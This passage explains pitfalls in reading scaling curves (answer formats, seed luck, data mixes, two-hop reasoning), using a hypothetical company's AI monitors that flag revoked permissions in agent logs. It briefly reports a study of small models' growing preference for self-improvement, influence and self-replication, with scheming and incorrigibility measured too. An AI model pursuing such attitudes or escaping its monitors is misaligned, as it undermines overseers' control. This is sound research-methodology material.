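Held and colleagues measured loss on written texts from ten regional collections of English and compared it with the loss on American English. The models improved on every variety, but the gap with American English changed differently across regions. For each tenfold increase in compute, the Canadian gap narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percent, depending on the training text, and the Singaporean gap hardly changed. The Nigerian gap widened by 0.3 to 0.8 percent and the Sri Lankan gap by 0.5 to 0.9 percent.

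Some rankings reversed as compute increased. With CommonPile, the models were initially slightly worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English, but the order switched at about 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. With DCLM Baseline, the Canadian and Sri Lankan curves crossed at 3 × 10^19. A company that tested only its smallest monitor could therefore pick the wrong weakness to work on. The paper also reports that by 10^20 FLOPs the Singaporean gap was about 2 percent and the Nigerian gap about 5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with such small slopes and such a late crossing.

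The slopes correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84 across the three training texts) with the number of English speakers online in each region when researchers compiled those texts. The starting levels showed no clear relation to that number. This fits the idea that the amount of relevant training text affects how fast a type improves. But the population figures are only a stand-in for the amount of text, and the comparison covers only ten regions.

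In a third study, Held and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to answers expressing risky attitudes. Answers in favour of self-improvement, influence and self-replication became more likely with scale. Scheming stayed nearly flat, with slopes between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and incorrigibility (resistance to correction) fell by 0.03 to 0.39 points. The models were small, had no training as assistants and chose between written answers, so the result is weak evidence of how a large agent would act.

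The same formula can compare two training methods on one test. Muon, an algorithm for adjusting the weights, clearly outperformed the standard AdamW in small models, but its advantage shrank as the models grew.

### Answer format

The answer format can change a scaling curve as much as the model can. Multiple-choice tests have two common formats. In one, the prompt lists the options and the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. In the other, the prompt contains only the question and the researcher compares the probabilities of full answers, such as "Nitrogen" and "Oxygen". Held and colleagues tried both on MMLU, along with a mixture that lists the options and scores the letter and text together ("A. Nitrogen"). R² is the share of the variation in loss that scale explained.

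| Format | R² of the loss fit | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.28 | 82.0% |
| Full answers, options not shown | 0.68 | 57.7% |
| Letter and full answer, options shown | 0.61 | 81.3% |

The fit with letters is probably poor because small models have not learned to connect a letter with the text beside it. They give all four letters similar probabilities, so their loss stays near the level of guessing even while their knowledge improves. Using full answers avoids this, but the model then splits probability between the correct answer and other ways of wording it.

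The best answer format depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared letters with full answers on 22 models and eight benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, average accuracy was 77.8 percent with letters and 41.5 percent with full answers. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it was 34.4 percent with letters and 70.8 percent with full answers. Including up to ten worked examples in the prompt reduced the differences but often did not remove them. If a researcher uses letters to test two types of failure and one of them resembles HellaSwag, part of the gap between the two curves will come from the format.

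Repeating an experiment does not reveal errors caused by the answer format if every run uses the same format. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found that fine-tuning lowered common-sense accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, with a drop in all 12 fine-tuned versions. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and allowed only a letter as the answer, they found a gain of 1.7 points instead and withdrew the claim. The letter-only prompt did not work for every kind of question, since it pushed the original model below chance on logic questions.

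A test format can also penalise small models more than large ones, which changes the slope of the scaling curve. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They borrowed the idea from developmental psychology, where a child who has an ability may still fail a task because the instructions are confusing. For grammar, the easy version compared the probabilities the model assigned to two sentences, and the demanding version asked it which sentence was more correct. For reasoning, the easy version offered fixed answers, and the demanding version required the model to write its own.

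Models generally scored lower on the demanding versions, and the difference shrank as models grew. This interaction with size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The difference also shrank during training in one 7-billion-parameter model. In the Pythia family, however, it stayed roughly the same across sizes. On the demanding version of the grammar task, the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance at every size, so there was no improvement to measure.

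If the company asks its monitors for a structured report with the step number, the rule and an explanation, the small ones may fail because they cannot write the report. The curve then falls steeply as larger models manage the format, and the company may mistake this for better detection of revoked permissions. If even the largest monitor cannot write the report, the curve stays flat regardless of how well the monitors detect violations. Scoring every size with both the report and a simple margin between "violation" and "no violation" shows the effect of the report format.

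### Size and data that rise together

Training every size at the same ratio of tokens to parameters also spoils the curve, because size and data then always grow together. This is true even though a roughly constant ratio gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget. The table applies the corrected loss law to the company's four monitors, trained with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β |
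|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 16 billion | 320 billion | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 64 billion | 1,280 billion | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The parameter term and the data term are almost identical at every size, so explaining all the improvement with the parameter term would fit these losses nearly as well as explaining it all with the data term.

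Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, work out why. With k tokens per parameter, D = kN, and the loss law becomes:

L = AN^(−α) + Bk^(−β)N^(−β) + E

If α and β are equal, this simplifies to (A + Bk^(−α))N^(−α) + E. The runs then determine only the sum in the brackets, so no number of runs can separate A from B. If the exponents differ slightly, A and B can be separated, but the estimates are unstable, and the instability grows as 1/(α − β)². The original Chinchilla exponents differ by 0.06 and the corrected ones by about 0.02, which makes the instability about nine times greater.

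Kricheli and colleagues then trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. They fitted scaling laws to runs at 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and to a grid of runs that combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data. The laws fitted to the grid predicted the losses of other runs better in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. On text from Wikipedia, the fit to the closely spaced ratios implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, where C is compute, and the fit to the grid implied C^0.68. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be 5 times as large according to the first fit and 23 times as large according to the second.

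The evidence from larger models is weaker. On ten public sets of training runs, grid-like subsets beat subsets with few ratios in only half of the comparisons. They won 53 to 76 percent of the comparisons in which only the grid-like subset had enough spread to pass the paper's mathematical test. The recommended design is still easy to follow. It uses two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with half the runs at each and model sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

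Published model families differ in whether they keep the amount of training data fixed as size increases. According to Hu and Frank's list, the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all trained on 2 trillion tokens, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. The Gemma model with 2 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 1,000 per parameter), while the one with 7 billion trained on 6 trillion (about 860 per parameter). If a failure appears in the smaller Gemma model but not the larger one, the extra text might explain the difference as much as the extra parameters do.

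The relative scaling laws have the same weakness, even though they come from IsoFLOP sets. The fits use only the best run at each compute budget, and model size and data increase together across those runs. Held and colleagues therefore also varied size and data separately for regional varieties of English. Increasing model size with the amount of data fixed shifted the gaps between varieties much as in the main experiment. Training a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens improved performance on all the varieties and left the gaps almost unchanged. This suggests that model size causes the shifts, but one very small model is limited evidence for ruling out an effect of data.

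With complete IsoFLOP sets, a researcher can find the best split of compute between model size and training data for each type of failure. Roberts and colleagues did this with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters, using the loss on the correct answer as their score. The best models for knowledge questions were larger and trained on less data than the best models for coding tasks. The difference remained when they gave both skills the same share of the training data, though they had enough compute to run that check only at their smallest budget. Increasing the share of code in the training data also raised the best model size for coding.

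### From a slope to a cause

A slope describes how one type of failure changed over the sizes tested, under one training recipe, but not why it changed. Held and colleagues' Qwen 3-style models became deeper as they became wider, so even a steep decline in one type of failure would not be enough to tell whether reducing it required more layers or simply more parameters.

A flat curve is just as ambiguous. On reflexives in a moved phrase, Llama-3 scored 55.0 percent with 8 billion parameters and 49.6 percent with 70 billion, which could be mistaken for an architectural limit. But Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a transformer with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens, replacing 1 percent of the text with passages containing the construction, and it scored 78.9 percent.

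## Can a flat curve be trusted to stay flat?

Suppose the company's four monitors miss 50, 43, 38 and 33 percent of the revoked permissions in a test with 1,000 of them. The later steps up in size help less than the first, and the company wants to know whether the miss rate will eventually stop falling. Let n be a monitor's size relative to the smallest one, so that n runs from 1 to 64. Two very different curves fit these results:

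error = 0.5n^(−0.1)

error = 0.2 + 0.3n^(−0.19)

The first curve approaches zero as n grows. The second never gets below 20 percent, as would happen if a fifth of the cases were impossible for the architecture at any size.

| Parameters | 0.5n^(−0.1) | 0.2 + 0.3n^(−0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 billion | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| 16 billion | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| 64 billion | 33.0% | 33.6% |
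| 256 billion | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| 4 trillion | 21.8% | 26.2% |
| 66 trillion | 16.5% | 23.6% |

Up to 64 billion parameters, the curves are never more than 0.7 percentage points apart. A miss rate measured on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the company cannot tell which curve its monitors are on. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 55,000 cases. Even that might not be enough, because the company has to estimate the constants and could choose a lower floor. The curve 0.1 + 0.4n^(−0.133), which levels off at 10 percent, stays within 0.3 points of the first curve over the tested range.

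The floor hardly matters for the next purchase, because both curves predict that a 256-billion-parameter monitor would have a miss rate of about 30 percent. Only the more optimistic curve ever reaches 20 percent, and that takes 9.5 trillion parameters.

Curve-fitting software returns a single best value for the floor, which is easy to mistake for a measurement of the architecture's limit. It is safer to fix the floor at several values, refit the other constants each time, and keep every floor that fits the data within sampling error. If zero is among them, the results are compatible with a purely parametric limit. If it isn't, the floor could still have a cause other than the architecture, such as wrong labels in the test.

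Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, include several kinds of plateau in one general formula. One constant stands for the error that remains when model size, data and everything else are at their best. Other terms set limits that depend on a single scarce input, such as data, and another constant stands for the error of a model that guesses. The formula also allows curves to bend. A simplified version with one bend and no floor is:

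error = b(1 + (n^c/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

While n^c is much smaller than d, the error stays at b. Once n^c is much larger than d, the error falls in proportion to n^(−c), and f determines how sharp the bend is. With b = 0.5, c = 0.5, d = 32 and f = 0.1, the error stays within a hundredth of a percentage point of 50 percent from 1 to 256 billion parameters, then falls to 25 percent at 4 trillion. Tests of the smaller models could not reveal this improvement, because they would give the same results if d were a thousand times larger and the improvement came at a much larger size.

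### Irregular curves

Many real tasks do not follow a simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. They compared the score on each task with the models' loss on held-out text, a common stand-in for scale, and looked for a relation that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation, such as:

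y = a·exp(cx) + b

Here y is the score and x is the loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, improved in this predictable way. The other 28 fell into five groups.

| Shape | What happens to the score as the loss improves |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It has no clear direction |
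| Breakthrough | It stays low and then rises steeply |

The 39 percent would probably be different for another set of experiments, because the shape depends on more than the task. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both the original study and a second one, and some had a different shape in the second. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the original study but improved cleanly in the second, which offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second study, where the models had only 20 million to 1 billion parameters and their losses covered too narrow a range for the trend to show. The trend was easier to see in the original study, which covered a wider range.

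Inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, can reverse with further scaling, so it isn't necessarily stronger evidence of an architectural limit than a flat curve. It reversed for the hardest questions in the study that grouped benchmark questions by difficulty. In 2023, Wei, Kim and colleagues reported the same U-shaped curve for tasks already known for inverse scaling, in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. A company whose largest monitor was at the bottom of the U would conclude that size was making the blind spot worse, even though still larger monitors would do better.

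### Luck in training

Two training runs with the same architecture, size and data can end differently, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. A number called the seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each network shape. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40.

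At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring cluster and a low-scoring one. As the networks got wider or deeper, the share of high-scoring runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at the size where the high-scoring cluster became the larger one.

Model families normally contain only one run per size, so the clusters are invisible. Suppose the chance that a training run produces a monitor that catches revoked permissions is 10, 20, 40 and 70 percent at the company's four model sizes, from smallest to largest. With one run per size, there is a 13 percent chance that all four fail and the curve is flat. There is a 30 percent chance that only the largest succeeds, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. Averaging over many seeds would produce a smooth rise, but the average would describe a half-competent monitor that no run produced. Plotting the share of successful runs and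 their typical score separately is more informative.

If even one 16-billion-parameter run learns the task, networks of that size can represent it and training can find the solution, so the company could try another seed before paying for more parameters. But if each run has only a 10 percent chance of success, it takes 22 runs to have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one success, which few companies could afford with a large model.

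Zhao and colleagues tried a method that needs less compute because it starts from existing language models. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then continued training with 80 seeds on a mixture of MMLU questions and news. With 10 percent MMLU questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two clusters. Runs in one cluster stayed near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while runs in the other scored 25 percent (the level of guessing) or more. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25 percent or higher. The smaller model did so too once MMLU questions made up more than 20 percent of the text, so extra examples had much the same effect as extra parameters.

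The clusters remained when the researchers used loss instead of accuracy, so a continuous score does not solve this problem. However, the method restarts only a small part of the network, and full training runs of large models may vary more or less than these did.

Random variation can also produce an inverse or U-shaped curve. In a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as networks got wider because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while average accuracy among the successful runs did not fall. In a grammar task, three-layer networks scored around 70 percent, while most six-layer networks scored 100 percent and a few scored zero because they had learned a different rule. Someone who trained only one network of each depth, with an unlucky seed for the deeper one, would see accuracy drop from around 70 percent to zero.

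Some plateaus are more robust. In the addition experiment, one-layer networks failed on the longer problems at every width tested, even though they were perfectly accurate on the lengths they had trained on. That is much better evidence for a limit on shallow networks than one flat curve would be.

### Two-hop questions

For several years, researchers have used flat curves to draw conclusions about models' failures on two-hop questions, and newer models have since provided a test of those conclusions. A two-hop question requires a model to combine two facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. Models usually manage this when they can write down the intermediate answer, but it is much harder when they have to answer immediately.

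In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps inside three Llama-2 models, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they converted the model's internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" into word probabilities and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name was more probable than when the prompt mentioned a different song. For the second hop, they calculated which small change to the internal state would make the name more probable, and checked whether this change would also bring the model's answer closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts that passed each check, in the layer where the share was highest. Chance is 50 percent.

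| Step | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop: identify the singer | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Second hop: use the singer to find the answer | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The first hop improved with model size, but the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggested this might point to a fundamental limitation in current architectures or pretraining. The three models trained on equal amounts of text, so the comparison isolates size better than most. But it covers only three sizes, and the method detects only one route to the answer, one layer at a time. A larger model could use other routes that the method would miss.

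Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, measured the final answers of 41 models. A model can seem to combine two facts when it has only seen the first and last items in the chain together, so they removed every question where both items appeared in the same document in a collection of 4.8 billion. They counted only cases in which the model knew both facts separately. GPT-4o answered 7.6 percent of these correctly without written reasoning and 92.8 percent with it. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones in the same family, and the paper concludes that adding parameters is not an effective way to improve this ability.

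GPT-4o succeeded 84.5 percent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5.7 percent of the time when it was a year. About 96 percent of the test questions go through a year, so the average almost entirely reflects performance on those questions. The paper's tentative explanation is that models see facts about countries together more often during training.

Invented facts let researchers control what a model has seen. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing anything first, they did no better than chance. The training data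 included immediate answers to two-hop questions about other characters, so a lack of practice with the format cannot explain the failure.

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so the model has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. To test whether the facts were stored in the wrong order, Balesni and colleagues trained layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed at chance. Training a middle layer to represent the spouse's identity did not help either.

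Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions correctly under other conditions: when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when only one was invented. For example, after learning the favourite programming languages of fictional people, it could sometimes name the creator of a person's favourite language. Average accuracy on questions with one invented fact was about 20 percent, a substantial share of what was possible given that the model knew the real-world fact in only about 65 percent of cases. The architecture can therefore combine facts under at least some conditions.

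Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) obtained a flat curve in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained networks with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters on invented biographies of 100,000 people, some of whom never appeared in a two-hop statement, which combines two facts. For those people, two-hop accuracy was 1 percent at every size, although the networks recalled at least 93 percent of the individual facts. Adding two-hop statements about the other people raised the smallest network's accuracy on them to as much as 76 percent, but did not improve accuracy on the people left out.

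Karmim and colleagues conclude that the cause is a lack of exposure and that adding parameters cannot make up for it. Their experiment is evidence that exposure matters, but three small networks are not enough to rule out an effect of size. The fictional programmers in the Llama 3 experiment had never appeared in a two-hop statement either, but the model could still combine facts about them. Having seen the intermediate item, such as the programming language, in many different contexts may be enough.

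### The 2026 results and filler tokens

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts unless they could reason in writing. One of his tests was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. By January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the answer immediately in all 128 attempts.

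They could also answer many harder questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) On a varied set of two-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 9.7 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 percent. On three-hop questions they scored 3.9 and 34 percent. Every model tested was at or near chance on four hops.

Gemini's scores depended partly on filler tokens, which are irrelevant text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. The table shows their effect.

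| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Filler tokens contain no information about the question, but the model processes each one through all its layers. This gives the model more positions at which to compute results that later positions can use through attention. Filler adds parallel computation rather than depth, because the number of layers stays the same. Repeating the question several times has a similar effect.

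The ability to benefit from filler tokens seems to be recent. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45 to 51 percent without written reasoning, whereas earlier work had found no benefit for models released before 2024. Adding filler to the prompt can therefore make a scaling curve steeper if only the stronger models benefit from it.

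The progress from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro refutes the claim that language models in general cannot answer two-hop questions immediately. It doesn't show that extra parameters made the difference, because the developers don't publish the models' sizes, and the models also differ in training data, training methods and possibly architecture. Claude Opus 4 even did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Llama-2 could still have an architectural limit if Gemini's design differs from it in some important way.

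Gemini's exact score is also somewhat uncertain, because users cannot switch off its written reasoning. The test discouraged reasoning in the prompt and marked any reply that included it as wrong, but a small amount of hidden reasoning could have gone unnoticed. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range, with 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and 43 benchmarks. But those models span seven years of development, so size is again only one of many differences between them.

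Controlled comparisons are expensive. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the same text, and each of the largest cost roughly $100,000. One test gave the models three people's birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked them to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would score 33 percent, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 percent when the prompt contained nothing else, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill. The first signs of improvement may therefore appear at about the size where the experiment becomes too expensive to repeat.

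Four-hop questions are now where two-hop questions were a few years ago. A fixed number of layers probably limits how many hops a model can make, but four does not seem to be too many for current models. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than 75 percent of four-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. It evidently has enough layers for four successive lookups in its prompt, so something else must cause its trouble with remembered facts. A monitor with the whole log in its prompt is closer to the easier case, where the facts are supplied.

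### A ceiling without a second architecture

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* infers more from flat accuracy than two-hop researchers usually have. Its main evidence is accuracy on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, which stayed between 19.2 and 20.4 percent in OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed the same pattern. Accuracy on arithmetic problems, however, rose from 2.4 to 31 percent. The paper takes the agreement between the two families as a sign that the plateau is architectural rather than specific to their training, although it later calls the question open.

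The agreement between the two model families is weak evidence of an architectural limit. Both are decoder-only transformers, the standard design in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, but they may also share a problem with their training data or the answer format. The experiment did not include a different architecture trained on the same text. If such a model had succeeded, an architectural limit would be a more plausible explanation, though still not a proven one.

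The scores are suspicious because all the models did worse than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. If models of every size always chose the same letter, and that letter were correct for 20 percent of the questions, the curve would be flat at 20 percent. The paper notes that the models have a systematic bias toward wrong answers but does not identify the bias.

Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with a ceiling. Before an experiment that swapped attention patterns between the OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, the models scored 50.0 and 43.8 percent on MMLU, more than twice the supposed maximum. The experiment may have used easier questions. It also probably used only 16 questions, since every MMLU score it produced is a multiple of one sixteenth.

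Other decoder-only transformers do not stop improving at this level. Allen-Zhu's standard transformers scored 53.2 percent on the whole of MMLU with 3 billion parameters and 60.6 percent with 8 billion, after training on the same number of tokens. Held and colleagues' Qwen 3-style transformers also improved on MMLU as compute increased. Neither result excludes a ceiling on mathematics questions alone. But the paper's advice that knowledge tasks benefit little from more than 1 to 2 billion parameters applies at most to OPT, Pythia and models trained like them. Those models most likely stopped improving because their training did not prepare them for these questions or for the multiple-choice format.

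## Is the model short of parameters or short of examples?

If larger monitors catch more revoked permissions, the small ones may have too few parameters, or they may have seen too few relevant examples. A scaling curve cannot distinguish these explanations if every model trained on the same mix of text. A better experiment is to train models of several sizes, repeating each size with different amounts of the relevant examples. Huang and colleagues did this, first with very simple networks and then with language models.

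### Unlimited data from the same mix

Their definitions compare two losses. L_C(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters that makes the best use of a limited compute budget. L_∞(N) is the loss the same model would reach with unlimited data. For a smaller model with N_s parameters and a larger one with N_l, the larger model's advantage is:

- learnable via data scaling if L_C(N_s) > L_C(N_l) but L_∞(N_s) < L_C(N_l)
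- learnable via model scaling if L_∞(N_s) > L_C(N_l) + ε, where ε is a small margin

Under the corrected loss law, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a loss 0.45 higher than one with 16 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. Training the smaller model on unlimited data would remove 0.36 of this gap, leaving 0.09. A model with 4 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens has a smaller lead over the 1-billion-parameter model, and unlimited data would remove all of it.

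Unlimited data here means more text from the same mix. If one in a million training examples involves revoked permissions, that share stays the same when the training set is ten times as large. The company could also increase the share, but the two definitions do not cover that option. Longer training may therefore fail to fix a blind spot that a different mix would fix easily.

### The utility rule

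To see what small models leave out, Huang and colleagues analysed a network that learns several tasks at once. Each task depends on several input features. A feature's strength on a task is how much the squared error on that task rises if the network ignores the feature. All tasks share one layer of width N, which can pass on N features.

Ignoring a feature is costly only when its task comes up, so the feature's contribution to the average loss is:

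utility = task frequency × feature strength

The paper proves that the network with the lowest loss keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose there are two tasks, each with five features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The table ranks the six features with the highest utility when the rare task makes up 5 or 10 percent of the examples.

| Rank | Rare task at 5% | Rare task at 10% |
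|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, first: 0.950 | Common, first: 0.900 |
| 2 | Common, second: 0.238 | Common, second: 0.225 |
| 3 | Common, third: 0.106 | Common, third: 0.100 |
| 4 | Common, fourth: 0.059 | Rare, first: 0.100 |
| 5 | Rare, first: 0.050 | Common, fourth: 0.056 |
| 6 | Common, fifth: 0.038 | Common, fifth: 0.036 |

When the rare task makes up 5 percent of the examples, a network of width 4 learns nothing about it, and a network of width 5 learns the task's first feature. At 10 percent, width 4 is enough to learn that feature. Even 6 percent would be enough, because the feature's utility would then be 0.060, just above the 0.059 of the common task's fourth feature.

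Both remedies reduce the error on the rare task from 1.46 to 0.46. However, at width 4 the rare feature replaces a common one, and the error on the common task rises from 0.04 to 0.10, which does not happen in the wider network.

In this example, a network of width 4 could learn four features of the rare task if it trained only on that task, so expressivity is not the problem. More data from the same mix would not help, because the utilities would stay the same.

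Huang and colleagues trained such networks on 32 tasks, and the errors closely matched the rule's predictions. They extended training from 100,000 steps to a million for six widths. Tasks that had not fitted into a network still did not improve, and their error stayed near that of always predicting the average. The order of learning depended on more than task frequency. When the rarest task was also the most complex, meaning its feature strengths declined most slowly, the networks learned its third feature before some of the weaker features of more common tasks.

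### Two invented tasks in language models

The researchers then trained OLMo-architecture language models with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. A natural task can take many forms, which makes it hard to count how often it occurs in so much text. The researchers therefore invented two tasks and inserted examples into the training text at known frequencies.

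The researchers picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example has two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer shows whether the first token has the lower value. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze". In the modular addition task, the answer is the token whose value equals the sum of the other two tokens' values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half of them for testing, so a model that only memorised its training pairs would fail.

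The frequencies ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch (the text a model processes between two updates of its weights) to one example every ten batches. A full run of 50,000 batches contains 5,000 examples at the lowest frequency.

Larger models learned both tasks from less frequent examples than smaller models needed. On modular addition, only larger models that saw frequent examples went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones.

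On the comparison task, the effect of model size depended on how many task examples each batch contained. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of every size followed roughly the same curve when the researchers plotted task loss against general language loss. Larger models moved along the curve faster, but smaller ones could catch up with more training. With one example per batch, the smaller models departed from the curve one after another, and their task losses levelled off at different values. Larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same compute. More data thus seemed to be enough to learn the task at the higher frequencies, but learning it from one example per batch seemed to require a larger model.

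The four larger models all have 16 layers and differ mainly in width. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rare tasks that require more depth.

The spacing of the examples also mattered. Huang and colleagues inserted the same total number of comparison examples either one per batch or in groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100, with longer gaps between larger groups. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps increased the task loss. A company that adds all its revoked-permission logs to the training text in a few large blocks could therefore get a worse monitor than one that spreads them evenly.

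### How small models forget

According to the paper, updates from common tasks erase what a small model has just learned about a rare one. In a network with a single neuron and two tasks, a rare example turns the neuron slightly toward the rare task, and each common example turns it back. After G common examples, about e^(−2ηG) of the gain remains, where η is the size of a training step. With η = 0.001, 14 percent is left after 1,000 common examples. A wider network can learn the common tasks almost completely. Those tasks then cause only weak updates, so progress on the rare task can accumulate.

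Huang and colleagues looked for this effect in the OLMo models by comparing gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights. They inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and calculated a reference gradient from all 10,000 pairs. They then measured the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) between the reference gradient and the gradients from actual batches. The measurements covered the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients.

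In batches that contained the task, the gradient's similarity to the task direction was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300-million model. For the 20-million model, it varied widely from batch to batch. When the gradient came from ordinary text alone, the similarity in the 1-billion model was 0.00008 ± 0.02, so on average ordinary text had almost no effect along that direction. In the 20-million model it was 0.10 ± 0.09, which the researchers interpret as random collisions between ordinary text and the task.

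This suggests that interference causes the failure but does not prove it. A positive similarity would by itself help the task, so any harm must come from the swings between batches. Random directions also tend to overlap more in a smaller network, whether or not the overlap affects learning. A more direct test would remove the conflicting part of the gradient while training a small model, which existing methods can do, and check whether the model learns the task.

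Huang and colleagues say that interference only partly explains why size helps, because larger models are also more expressive and use data more efficiently. They did not test language models much larger than 4 billion parameters or models trained on unusually large amounts of data. They chose task frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo models learn from ordinary text, so the results may not apply to extremely rare tasks. In the language models, they varied only frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define.

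### How many examples is a larger model worth?

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how model size and the frequency of examples trade off. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20 percent of the text, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, even after 512 billion tokens in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30 percent.

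Model size had a similar threshold. With the share of biographies fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then quickly rose above 60 percent. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of thresholds for calculating the slope between two points, so the effect isn't confined to memorised facts.

In another experiment, they gave the biographies different frequencies and recorded the lowest frequency at which each model still learned them. This threshold fell in proportion to N^(−1.152), where N is the number of parameters. A fact ten times rarer therefore requires about seven times as many parameters. If the same relation held for the company's monitors, increasing them from 64 to 256 billion parameters would help about as much as providing five times as many examples. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiment, which used small models and invented biographies.

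The trade-off looks very different in Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 16 existing models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance and fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

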